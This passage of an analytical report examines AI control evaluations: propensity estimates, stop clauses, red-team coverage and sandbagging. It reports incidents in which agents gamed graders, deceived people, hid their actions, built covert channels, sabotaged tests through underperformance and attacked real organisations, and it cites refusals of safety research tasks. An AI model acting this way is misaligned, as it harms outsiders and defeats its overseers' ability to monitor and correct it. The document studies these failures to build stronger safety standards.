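A developer might also break a promise to stop. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that companies won't necessarily withdraw a model that they have caught trying to escape. Keeping it in use could sometimes be defensible, for instance if its work would greatly reduce the danger from other AI systems. The probability of avoiding harm is then the chance of catching the model before it succeeds when the developer has no earlier examples to learn from, multiplied by the same chance with one example, and so on. Each chance should be higher than the last, because caught attempts help the developer improve its defences. Redwood Research guesses that continued use would add one to five times the risk run before the first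 catch. If that initial risk was 2 percent, continued use could add up to 10 percentage points.

The essay also sets out the minimum a reasonable company should do: disclose the finding, halt nearly all use of that model and any model at least as capable, and resume only if independent experts believe that this is the best way to reduce risk. Its author doubts that companies which keep using such models will be this responsible.

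For a standard, a stop clause would be simpler than modelling everything that might follow a catch. The risk estimate would cover use up to the first strong evidence of scheming, when the developer would have to stop. Restarting would require a new estimate that took the scheming as established. The clause would have to define a catch, and the OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts after apparently misreading a user's instruction would be a hard case. A company that could dismiss every incident as a misreading would never have to stop, so c should be the rate at which the developer catches an attempt and recognises it as deliberate.

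Stopping the agent helps only if staff catch it in time, which depends on whether the harm is reversible. Suppose 1 percent of attempts get past RobotCorp's safeguards, and staff later discover four in five of those. If the agent has planted a fault in software that no robot has run yet, staff can remove it. The effective success rate then falls to 0.2 percent per attempt, and the risk over the deployment falls from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. If the agent has sent secret designs to an outsider, staff cannot recover them, and the risk stays at 2 percent. The evaluator has to decide in advance which kind of harm counts as a success for the red team.

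These choices also affect how much testing a limit requires. With a 50 percent catch rate and a stop clause, a developer would need about 6,000 clean trials to meet CeSIA's 0.1 percent limit. With 100 attempts and no response to catches, it would need about 300,000.

### Exempting, setting to one and bounding below one

A standard that excuses developers from estimating propensity could either drop the requirement to state or justify a value, or tell developers to set propensity to one. Neither option requires evidence about the model's intentions, but they produce different risk assessments. A developer who claims that propensity cannot exceed some value below one does have to produce evidence for that bound.

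Here is what each treatment gives when the conditional risk is 2 percent, leaving aside harm from models that are not misaligned:

| Treatment of propensity | Evidence required | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt it | None | Not stated |
| Set it to one | None | At most 2% |
| Bound it at 10% | Evidence that it is no higher than 10% | At most 0.2% |

If a developer is exempt from estimating propensity, it can publish the conditional risk and leave readers to multiply it by whatever propensity they find plausible. The assessment then has no single risk figure that anyone can compare with a limit or add to other risks. Setting propensity to one provides that figure, and a developer that finds it unfairly high has a reason to look for evidence that propensity is lower.

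The gap between 2 percent and 0.2 percent in the table is propensity credit. Developers already claim such credit, but in words rather than numbers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made the general claim that models trained under its current practices are "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. If that means a probability of 10 percent, it reduces the estimated risk tenfold, and if it means 1 in 1,000, a thousandfold.

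A single incident can also eliminate propensity credit. In Redwood Research's example, the developer starts with a 25 percent probability of scheming and a 10 percent risk conditional on scheming, for an overall estimate of 2.5 percent. The developer then catches the model trying to escape, which raises the probability of scheming to 100 percent. The attempt also shows that the safeguards worked well and helps the developer improve them, so the conditional risk falls to 2 percent and the overall estimate drops slightly, to 2 percent. If the developer had learned nothing about the safeguards, the overall estimate would have quadrupled to 10 percent. A developer who had set propensity to one would have reported 10 percent from the beginning.

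In practice, proponents assume a propensity of one only for some models. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* suggests using capability tests to decide which models could plausibly be scheming, and then assuming that all of those are. The essay says it would be better to assign a probability to each possible set of scheming models, but that there seems to be no principled way to do so. The capability tests in effect give each model a propensity for scheming of either zero or one, so a test error could remove a dangerous model from the calculation.

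### Break-even propensity

Setting propensity to one may give a risk that is too high to accept. Suppose RobotCorp's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm over the deployment. A conditional risk of 2 percent exceeds it by a factor of 200. RobotCorp could still meet the limit if its agent were unlikely enough to attempt harm, and the break-even propensity gives the threshold:

break-even propensity = tolerable risk / conditional risk = 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.5 percent.

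RobotCorp doesn't need to know the propensity exactly. It needs convincing evidence that the propensity is below 0.5 percent. The better its safeguards, the less it has to show:

| Conditional risk over the deployment | Break-even propensity for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 63% | 0.016% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

In the last row, the safeguards alone meet the limit, so propensity doesn't matter. The first row matches the developer who ignores 100 failed attempts. In that case, the evidence would have to show that propensity is below about 1 in 6,000.

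A threshold of half a percent is demanding but not absurd. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, a clean result on a test that detects 95 percent of hidden goals lowered a prior of 10 percent to 0.55 percent, just above the threshold. With a prior of 1 percent, a test that detects 60 percent would be enough. Two reviewers with different priors could therefore agree about the safeguards and the test but disagree about whether RobotCorp may use the agent.

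The break-even propensity falls further if other harms use up part of the limit. If honest mistakes already account for half of the 1 in 10,000, it drops to about 0.25 percent. It also falls if the evaluation understates the conditional risk. Redwood Research thinks that when a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1 percent, the real figure is probably between 5 and 20 percent. A conditional risk of 1 percent would give a break-even propensity of 1 percent, while Redwood's range would give 0.05 to 0.2 percent.

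Redwood Research, which originated the worst-case method, doubts that developers of highly capable models could reach a very low conditional risk under the most conservative assumptions. It suggests that a 10 percent chance of scheming and a 10 percent risk conditional on scheming could together keep the overall risk at 1 percent. It therefore expects that some developers may need to rely partly on estimates of propensity.

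### Testing ability instead of intent

Proponents assume misalignment mainly because it replaces questions about what a model wants with questions about what it can do. Redwood Research writes that "evaluating control just requires evaluating capabilities". Redwood sees no way to tell with current techniques whether a well-behaved model is aligned, but a red team can test whether the model is able to defeat a given set of safeguards.

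Redwood Research compares this with corporate security. A careful company assumes that some employees are disloyal, rather than trying to prove that all are loyal, and arranges its systems so that a few disloyal ones cannot do much damage. It still has to work out what they could do, which is difficult but familiar work.

Sandbagging can still distort capability tests. To counter it, evaluators can train the model on examples of good performance, but Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* warns that this may teach the model something new and make it look more dangerous than it is. Evaluators can reduce this error by using a wide range of tasks and keeping the training tasks separate from the test tasks.

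A fixed worst-case assumption would also help regulators by limiting selective reporting. If developers may argue that their model lacks some trait a schemer would need, they can run many weak experiments and report the ones that came out well, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. A Redwood Research author thinks worst-case assumptions would allow standards that are clearer and harder to game, but has become less enthusiastic, mainly because it now seems unlikely that anyone will hold AI companies to standards this strict. The author still thinks it would be reasonable to require these assumptions if governments or companies had the will to require proof that the risk of an AI takeover was below 1 percent.

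Evaluators assume that the model is hostile, knows the safeguards and has a good strategy, but they measure how well it carries out an attack instead of assuming the worst case. The conditional risk is therefore an empirical estimate, even with propensity set to one. If evaluators also assumed perfect execution, every capable model would fail and the test would be pointless.

The obvious objection is that assuming misalignment only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Redwood Research largely concedes this, and one of its headings reads "You can't completely escape from methodological messiness". Someone still has to judge which models are too weak to scheme, and whether the red team has been given help that makes it stronger than any real model or has missed abilities that a real model would use. The estimate that a measured 1 percent means 5 to 20 percent in reality is also a judgement, and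 it would be hard to defend to a reviewer who preferred 3 percent or 40 percent.

Setting propensity to one moves some of the uncertainty to questions that people can check or act on. An inspector can check whether the monitoring was running, and a regulator can require a developer to stop using a model that is caught misbehaving, but neither can directly check whether a model has a hidden goal. The strength of the red team is harder to verify. A developer can set propensity to one and still report too low a risk if the real model is better at defeating the safeguards than the people and models that tested them.

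## What the assumption of misalignment includes and leaves out

Evaluators who set propensity to one still have to decide what kind of attempt the model will make, because the red team has to act out a specific one. Two evaluators who choose different kinds could both say they tested the worst case, yet report very different success rates for the same safeguards.

### Five choices behind a worst case

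Before its red team could start work, RobotCorp would have to settle at least five things about the hostile agent:

| Trait | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ship a dangerous fault in a robot | Cause any serious harm, including to outsiders |
| Patience | Acts on its first opportunity | Waits up to a year for its best one |
| Copies | Works alone | Works with 100 copies that can exchange messages |
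| Knowledge of the safeguards | Knows what it sees in its work | Has read a full description |
| Willingness to be caught | Holds back unless it expects to stay hidden | Accepts getting caught |

A red team trying to ship a faulty robot routine has no reason to test whether the agent could attack another company, so the team's success rate is evidence only about faulty routines.

Patience can matter even more. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success on 999 of the agent's 1,000 tasks and a 40 percent chance on the other. A red team that can wait for the best task will have a 40 percent chance of success, while one that must act on its first opportunity will almost always have only a 1 percent chance.

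A promise to stop at the first catch can fail to limit the risk when many copies act at once. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of being caught, the promise holds the total risk to about 2 percent when attempts come one after another. But if 100 copies each make one attempt at the same moment, the first catch comes too late to stop the rest, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, assuming that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

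A standard cannot require the most dangerous setting for every trait, because every system would fail. With unlimited copies and time, any attempt with a success rate above zero will eventually succeed. The standard has to include limits, such as one year and 20 copies, and the reasons those limits fit the deployment. Reviewers can then dispute the figures, which they can't do if the developer only writes "worst case".

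For willingness to be caught, it isn't even clear which setting is the most dangerous.

### Careful and reckless models

Control evaluations began as a response to scheming, and there are good reasons to fear schemers most. An evaluator can often catch a model that simply wants a high score by giving it a task where misconduct would raise its score and watching what it does. A schemer might suspect a test and behave well, so developers look for the abilities a careful schemer would need. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers the model's opaque reasoning, its ability to keep secrets and its capacity for "careful and decisive action".

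But a careful model may act so rarely that a clumsy one is more dangerous. For example, a careful agent might make one attempt a year, with a 5 percent chance of success, while a reckless agent might make an attempt on each of 1,000 tasks, with a 0.1 percent chance of success each time. RobotCorp withdraws either agent the first time it catches an attempt.

| Chance of catching each reckless attempt | Risk from the reckless agent | Risk from the careful agent |
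|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 5% |
| 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% |

The careful agent is worse than the reckless one only if RobotCorp catches more than about 1.9 percent of the reckless attempts, which any company with working monitoring should do easily.

An evaluation that assumes scheming can also cover reckless models, because a schemer is free to act recklessly whenever that works better. If the red team may choose any strategy, its best result already covers the reckless agent. But the evaluators must let the red team act openly, and they rule that out if they score only successes that nobody notices. The reckless model must also act somewhere the evaluation covered, and in the summer of 2026 two groups of agents did not.

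### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

In July 2026, UK AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Its *Incident Report* states that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent.

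In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

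The test conditions contributed to the agents going out of bounds. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed.

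According to UK AISI, the agent did all this to finish its task, and the deception was a by-product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others that summer to two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI's replays of the incident support both. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when researchers made clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Its invalid reasoning about whether targets were real also always favored the conclusion that they were not.

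Kumari reports Anthropic's own replay figures in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem isn't confined to one model.

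The agent attacked strangers in a fifth of its runs, so it was not scheming patiently. It did hide things, but mainly from the people it was trying to fool. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may well be true, but the model was running at AISI, where those systems were absent.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examine the records over six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more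 than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. They went looking for a way to make the automatic grader pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gave these motives, with most agents having several:

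| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Some of the agents were copies of that same model, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them about the agents' conduct.

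The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried. The agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about hiding from people.

The agents were not especially discreet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI agents covert cooperation*, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and OpenAI did not discover that some had gained administrator powers until they caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI removed their message system and resumed its experiments, but within days agents had built another. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

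When harm is a side effect of some other goal, a model that is misinformed about the safeguards may do more damage than a well-informed one. The agents worked out within hours how to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got them. They spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI was not using. Better-informed agents could have submitted their answers and stopped. The usual assumption that knowing more about the safeguards can only help a model holds when the model wants to cause harm, since it can ignore what it knows.

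A red team would probably have had little trouble showing that either setting was unsafe. Nobody had asked one to in a way that prevented the incidents, because companies usually plan control evaluations around the products they deploy. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in that summer's incidents was the lack of monitoring. UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A standard should therefore count testing and training as uses of the model, with their own safeguards and conditional risk. Otherwise a developer could report an excellent result for its coding product while the same model attacks someone during testing or training.

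### Widening the test beyond scheming

One proposal for such cases is to drop scheming from the definition. A control evaluation would then put an upper bound on the risk from a model's worst behaviour in deployment, whatever the cause. Evaluators would trust a model only if its behaviour in the evaluation was representative of its behaviour in deployment in every respect that matters for safety. A red team would play the part of any model that did not meet this condition.

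The proposal starts from a model that has passed thorough tests of its behaviour. Such a model could still be much more dangerous in use, either because it meets different inputs or because it gets many more chances to do harm. This leaves four main kinds of untrusted model:

- a model that fakes good behaviour during tests;
- a model that an outsider can talk into misbehaving;
- a model whose training data somebody has poisoned;
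- a model that misbehaves too rarely for tests to notice.

RobotCorp would gain a good deal from the wider definition. If its agent shipped a dangerous fault, customers would be hurt just as badly whether the agent had schemed or had followed instructions that a criminal hid in a document. The company would also avoid arguments about whether an incident was really scheming. The result would cover harm from models that are not misaligned, which the scheming-only calculation leaves in its second term.

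There is evidence that models without a long-term plan can behave much like schemers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other companies' systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, apparently to get high scores. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

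The drawback of the wider evaluation is a higher risk estimate. Different kinds of untrusted model have different abilities, and a criminal who poisons the training data might also teach the model an effective attack. Say RobotCorp's safeguards fail against a schemer 2 percent of the time and against a poisoned agent 4 percent of the time, so the failure rate in the wider evaluation is 4 percent. With a tolerable risk of 1 in 10,000, the break-even propensity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, and RobotCorp must now show that all the kinds of misconduct together are less likely than that. Many people who would accept such a claim about scheming would reject it about agents that outsiders can manipulate.

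Evaluators can avoid testing each kind of misalignment separately by giving the red team every advantage at once, as if the model were scheming, poisoned and under an outsider's influence. This is simpler, but such a model may not exist, and developers will want to relax the assumption once it leads to unacceptable results.

Even the wider definition doesn't fit Mythos 5 well. Its four kinds are what remains after ordinary testing has found no faults, and ordinary testing of Mythos 5 found many. A standard would need another category for models that people continue to use despite known faults, and for those models, setting propensity to one is hardly a pessimistic assumption.

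### Underperformance on safety research

All the calculations so far assume a distinct attempt that either succeeds or fails. Suppose RobotCorp also uses an agent to look for faults in its other AI systems. A misaligned agent could do this job slightly badly all year. A monitor would have no single action to block, and no attempt would be caught, so the deployment would continue.

The damage could still be large. If an honest agent would find 80 percent of the faults and this one finds 78 percent, it will miss 200 more out of every 10,000. RobotCorp would need about 2,500 cases with known faults to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shortfall, using a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the agent found only 70 percent of the faults, RobotCorp would need about 110 cases.

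Both figures depend on the honest score, which RobotCorp doesn't know because it is the score the same model would get if it were trying. RobotCorp could compare the agent with other models or with people, but a 2-point gap might just mean that the agent is a little less skilled.

The red team would instead have to make the work as bad as it can without the reviewers noticing. Setting propensity to one would then mean assuming that the agent underperforms by as much as the red team did on every task. The result would be an amount of lost work, such as 200 missed faults. A standard would need a separate limit for it, because it is not directly comparable to a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident.

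There is little direct evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused safety-related tasks. An open refusal is far easier to deal with than secretly poor work, since the company can give the task to somebody else. The absence of confirmed sabotage is reassuring about blatant cases, but a slight drop in quality is the hardest kind of sabotage to confirm.

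### Misconduct that spreads between agents

Groups of agents pose a different problem because one agent's behavior can change another's. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, and that misalignment may arise in many copies at once. Even AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 may not have been independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

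In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. In most team experiments, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

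| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33 percent came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

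Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours with no label marking it as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it was 12 percent after three rounds. On the networks' second problem, however, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

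About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents were the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Gaming a faulty test is also much less serious than attacking a company. So the percentages don't transfer to other models or to serious harm, but a test of single agents would clearly have been misleading about how gpt-5.6-luna behaves in a team.

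Dependence between agents also weakens a clean test result, just as reworded scenarios do. Suppose RobotCorp tests 10 groups of 256 agents and none of them misbehaves. The upper limit on the rate is about 0.12 percent if all 2,560 trials are independent, and about 26 percent if agents in a group always do the same thing. For cases in between, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

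n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between its members. A correlation of just 0.1 would reduce 2,560 trials to about 97 and raise the limit to about 3 percent.

If evaluators have already set propensity to one, contagion cannot make the agents any more willing, but it can still make them act at the same time. That is how the risk rose from 2 percent to 63 percent with 100 copies, assuming independent attempts. If all 100 copies relied on the same weakness, there would be a 1 percent chance that all succeeded and a 99 percent chance that none did. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but a hundred faults in a hundred products might be much worse than one, so the evaluator would also have to revise the size of the harm.

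In Vaid's results on rejected cheats, the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway. In a separate experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. If RobotCorp withdrew only the agent it had caught, others that had seen the attempt could still cheat. For groups of agents, a promise to stop at the first catch therefore has to cover every agent that could have seen the attempt, and probably the shared record too.

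### Covert action for good reasons

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to help others. Wijk and colleagues found agents that shared discoveries with no benefit to their own tasks, and some that gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agent called this "altruistic". An agent might similarly deceive its developer because it believes the developer is about to make a mistake.

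Such an agent is still misaligned, and its motive doesn't affect whether a given action gets past the safeguards. If RobotCorp's agent secretly changes a robot's software to protect customers, and the change makes the arm swing too fast and injure someone, the injury is the same as if the agent had intended it.

Evaluators need to define harm more carefully. Suppose the agent secretly delays an update that it correctly believes is dangerous. This would count as a successful attempt if harm includes loss of control over releases, but not if it includes only injuries. It would be odd for the answer to depend on whether the agent meant well, so evaluators should list the forbidden actions and outcomes without mentioning motives.

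An agent's motive affects which strategies a red team should try. An agent that acts for others may be willing to get caught, in which case the threat of withdrawal won't deter it. A red team that treats getting caught as a defeat every time would never try the sacrifices that some of OpenAI's agents made.

Good motives can also hold an agent back. During the attack, one agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data and asked the other agents for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. Evaluators who ignore such scruples still get a valid upper limit, though a higher one than necessary, but the limit could be too low if they ignore an agent's willingness to get caught.

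## Which models a control evaluation can speak for

A red team that is willing to try anything may still be less capable than the model it plays. Suppose RobotCorp hires five security engineers to act as its coding agent, and 2 percent of their attempts to ship a dangerous fault succeed. RobotCorp can treat 2 percent as an upper limit on the agent's own success rate only if the engineers are at least as good as the agent at the tasks an attack would involve. A more capable attacker might succeed 10 percent of the time against the same safeguards.

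Write s(a) for the probability that an attacker of ability a defeats a fixed set of safeguards, and r for the ability of the red team. As long as extra ability never makes an attacker less successful,

s(a) ≤ s(r) for every a ≤ r.

Capability coverage is the range of model abilities for which the evaluation's result holds. Here the result covers every model with an ability of r or less, but gives no upper bound for more able models.

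In practice, ability is made up of several skills. An attack on RobotCorp might take programming skill, an understanding of how reviewers think and good timing, and a red team that is worse than the agent at any of these could miss an attack that depends on it. Current models have very uneven skills. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but do much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

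### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good instructions, tools and training. If RobotCorp tests its agent with basic tools and finds it weaker than the engineers, the same model could still surpass them when a customer gives it better tools.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to safety arguments for AI, says a red team will probably miss the best software to put around a model for a given task. It recommends allowing a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model can manage only a much easier version, better tools are unlikely to make it capable of the original. In a control evaluation, the equivalent would be to give the red team extra advantages and see whether it does any better. If the red team still succeeds only 2 percent of the time with twice as long to prepare, the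 result probably holds for somewhat stronger attackers too. But nobody knows how large an improvement in tools the extra time represents, so evaluators have to judge the size of the margin.

The design of a test can also hide a model's ability. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete a secret second task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic put the secret task in the model's prompt, and notes that this may make the model more likely to give itself away than a hidden goal of its own would. The researchers tuned the prompt for the best performance and tried a version of the model that refused fewer harmful requests. Neither step significantly raised the success rate, so bad prompting and refusals probably don't explain the low scores, though putting the secret in the prompt still might.

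### When the model plays the red team

The simplest way to give the red team the same ability as the model being evaluated is to have that model play the red team. This works only if the model tries. An aligned model might hold back because it is reluctant to cause harm even in a test, and a misaligned model has a reason to lose on purpose, since a poor performance makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

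Redwood Research argues that control evaluations only have to test capabilities. This is true when people play the red team. But when the model plays the red team, its score measures its ability only if it is trying, and whether it tries depends on its propensities.

Assuming misalignment makes this problem worse. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are misaligned, and suppose that 6 of those 10 would deliberately lose while everyone else tries. The chance that a model picked at random lost on purpose is 6 percent. But an evaluator who sets propensity to one has assumed that the model is among the misaligned 10, and for them the chance is 60 percent. Suppose every model scores 2 percent as the red team, but those that held back could really have succeeded 20 percent of the time. The conditional risk is then

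0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%,

more than six times the measured figure.

Researchers can check whether auditors would notice such behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. One did badly on a broad range of tasks, so that comparing its scores would raise less suspicion, and the other on only a few, so that the auditors had less to find. The auditors had to flag cases where a model scored at least 10 percentage points lower without the password. The researchers could check the auditors' answers because they had the password, but nobody has a password for a model that learned to underperform by itself.

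Balesni and colleagues suggest comparing each model with its predecessors, since a more capable model that suddenly does worse may be underperforming on purpose. In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did worse than the less capable Claude Opus 4.6 on two tests of covert ability, one of which involved keeping a password secret over long conversations. Anthropic thought deliberate underperformance unlikely, because the model would have had to plan a well-calibrated failure without revealing any of that reasoning. In one run of a separate test, however, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good submissions and picked a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

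### Whether training makes a model try

Supporters of control evaluations can reasonably reply that evaluators can train the model to attack successfully, because they can measure whether an attack succeeded. This training should stop the model from holding back, whatever the cause, so evaluators don't need to know the model's goals.

One way is to train the model on examples of excellent performance. Balesni and colleagues list three conditions for this to work:

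- The model cannot resist the training.
- Whoever produced the examples is at least as capable as the model would be if it tried.
- The examples use methods that suit the model.

To illustrate the last condition, they imagine a model that solves physics problems best by simulation. If all its training examples derive exact solutions, it will learn to avoid its best method. Deliberate resistance may be far beyond current models, but a model that takes hundreds of steps on a long task will reach situations its training examples didn't cover, and it might notice this and start holding back again. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether advanced models could do this.

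Training by reward doesn't need expert examples, but it can strengthen only behavior the model already produces sometimes. If the model uses its best strategy in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, a training run of 1,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of including it. A model hiding the strategy might never use it.

Reward training can also produce unrealistically high scores, which Anthropic expects would happen if a model were simply trained to get past a monitor. A red team that is too strong still gives a valid upper bound, but RobotCorp might have to reject an agent that is safe enough to use. Anthropic would prefer to train a hidden goal into the model and see whether it can keep the goal secret during ordinary work. Because Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for the secret-task tests, and the model could probably tell that they were tests, Anthropic could not rule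 out that it had deliberately underperformed.

The reply is therefore strongest for short tasks that a computer can score and the model can repeat thousands of times, and much weaker for a year-long plan with one chance at the end. Even so, the remaining propensity question is narrower. Evaluators only have to estimate whether the model could keep holding back while they train it to do its best, rather than whether it would ever attempt harm. They can study this by building models that underperform on purpose and checking whether training restores their scores.

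### More time in deployment than in the test

A model that is no more capable than the red team may still have longer to look for weaknesses. Suppose RobotCorp's engineers have a 2 percent chance each week of finding a serious flaw in the safeguards. In a four-week exercise, they would have about an 8 percent chance of finding it. An agent that searched for a year, with the same weekly chance, would have a 65 percent chance.

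Models also do better with more resources. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a June 2026 evaluation in which UK AISI ran frontier models on software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity tasks, and their scores depended on how much text they could generate and how many attempts they had. METR typically gives a model six runs at each task, with limits on time and text, so its scores measure ability under those limits.

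Balesni and colleagues point out that repetition usually favours the red team, which can fail, learn and try again, while a deployed model that fails will probably be caught. But an agent could study its surroundings for months without attempting anything that could be caught. To address this, the developer can limit how long the agent runs and how much it remembers, and give the red team at least as much time. These limits make the agent less useful, especially to customers who want it for projects that last for months.

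### What human testers can stand in for

Human red teams still have several advantages over the models they stand in for. They can learn from failed attempts, read a company's security procedures, use a search engine that the model lacks, and get help from weaker AI models that they trust. Balesni and colleagues give these as reasons to think that red teams may be strong enough for now. A METR researcher who stood in for the model at Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, though METR judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit.

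The red team's advantages don't measure how far people are ahead of models, and they aren't permanent. A developer that lets its agent search the internet or read internal documents quickly removes two of them. The advantage in judgement and stealth lasts only while models remain weak at both. People are also slower than models, so no human team could test an attack that required reading a million lines of code overnight.

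### Models that outgrow their tests

To know whether a result covers a model, evaluators have to measure the model's ability, and in 2026 several of the best tests became too easy. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, in May METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

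METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate an upper limit on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and Understanding AI reports that METR's 95 percent interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are hard enough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models.

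In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
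| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

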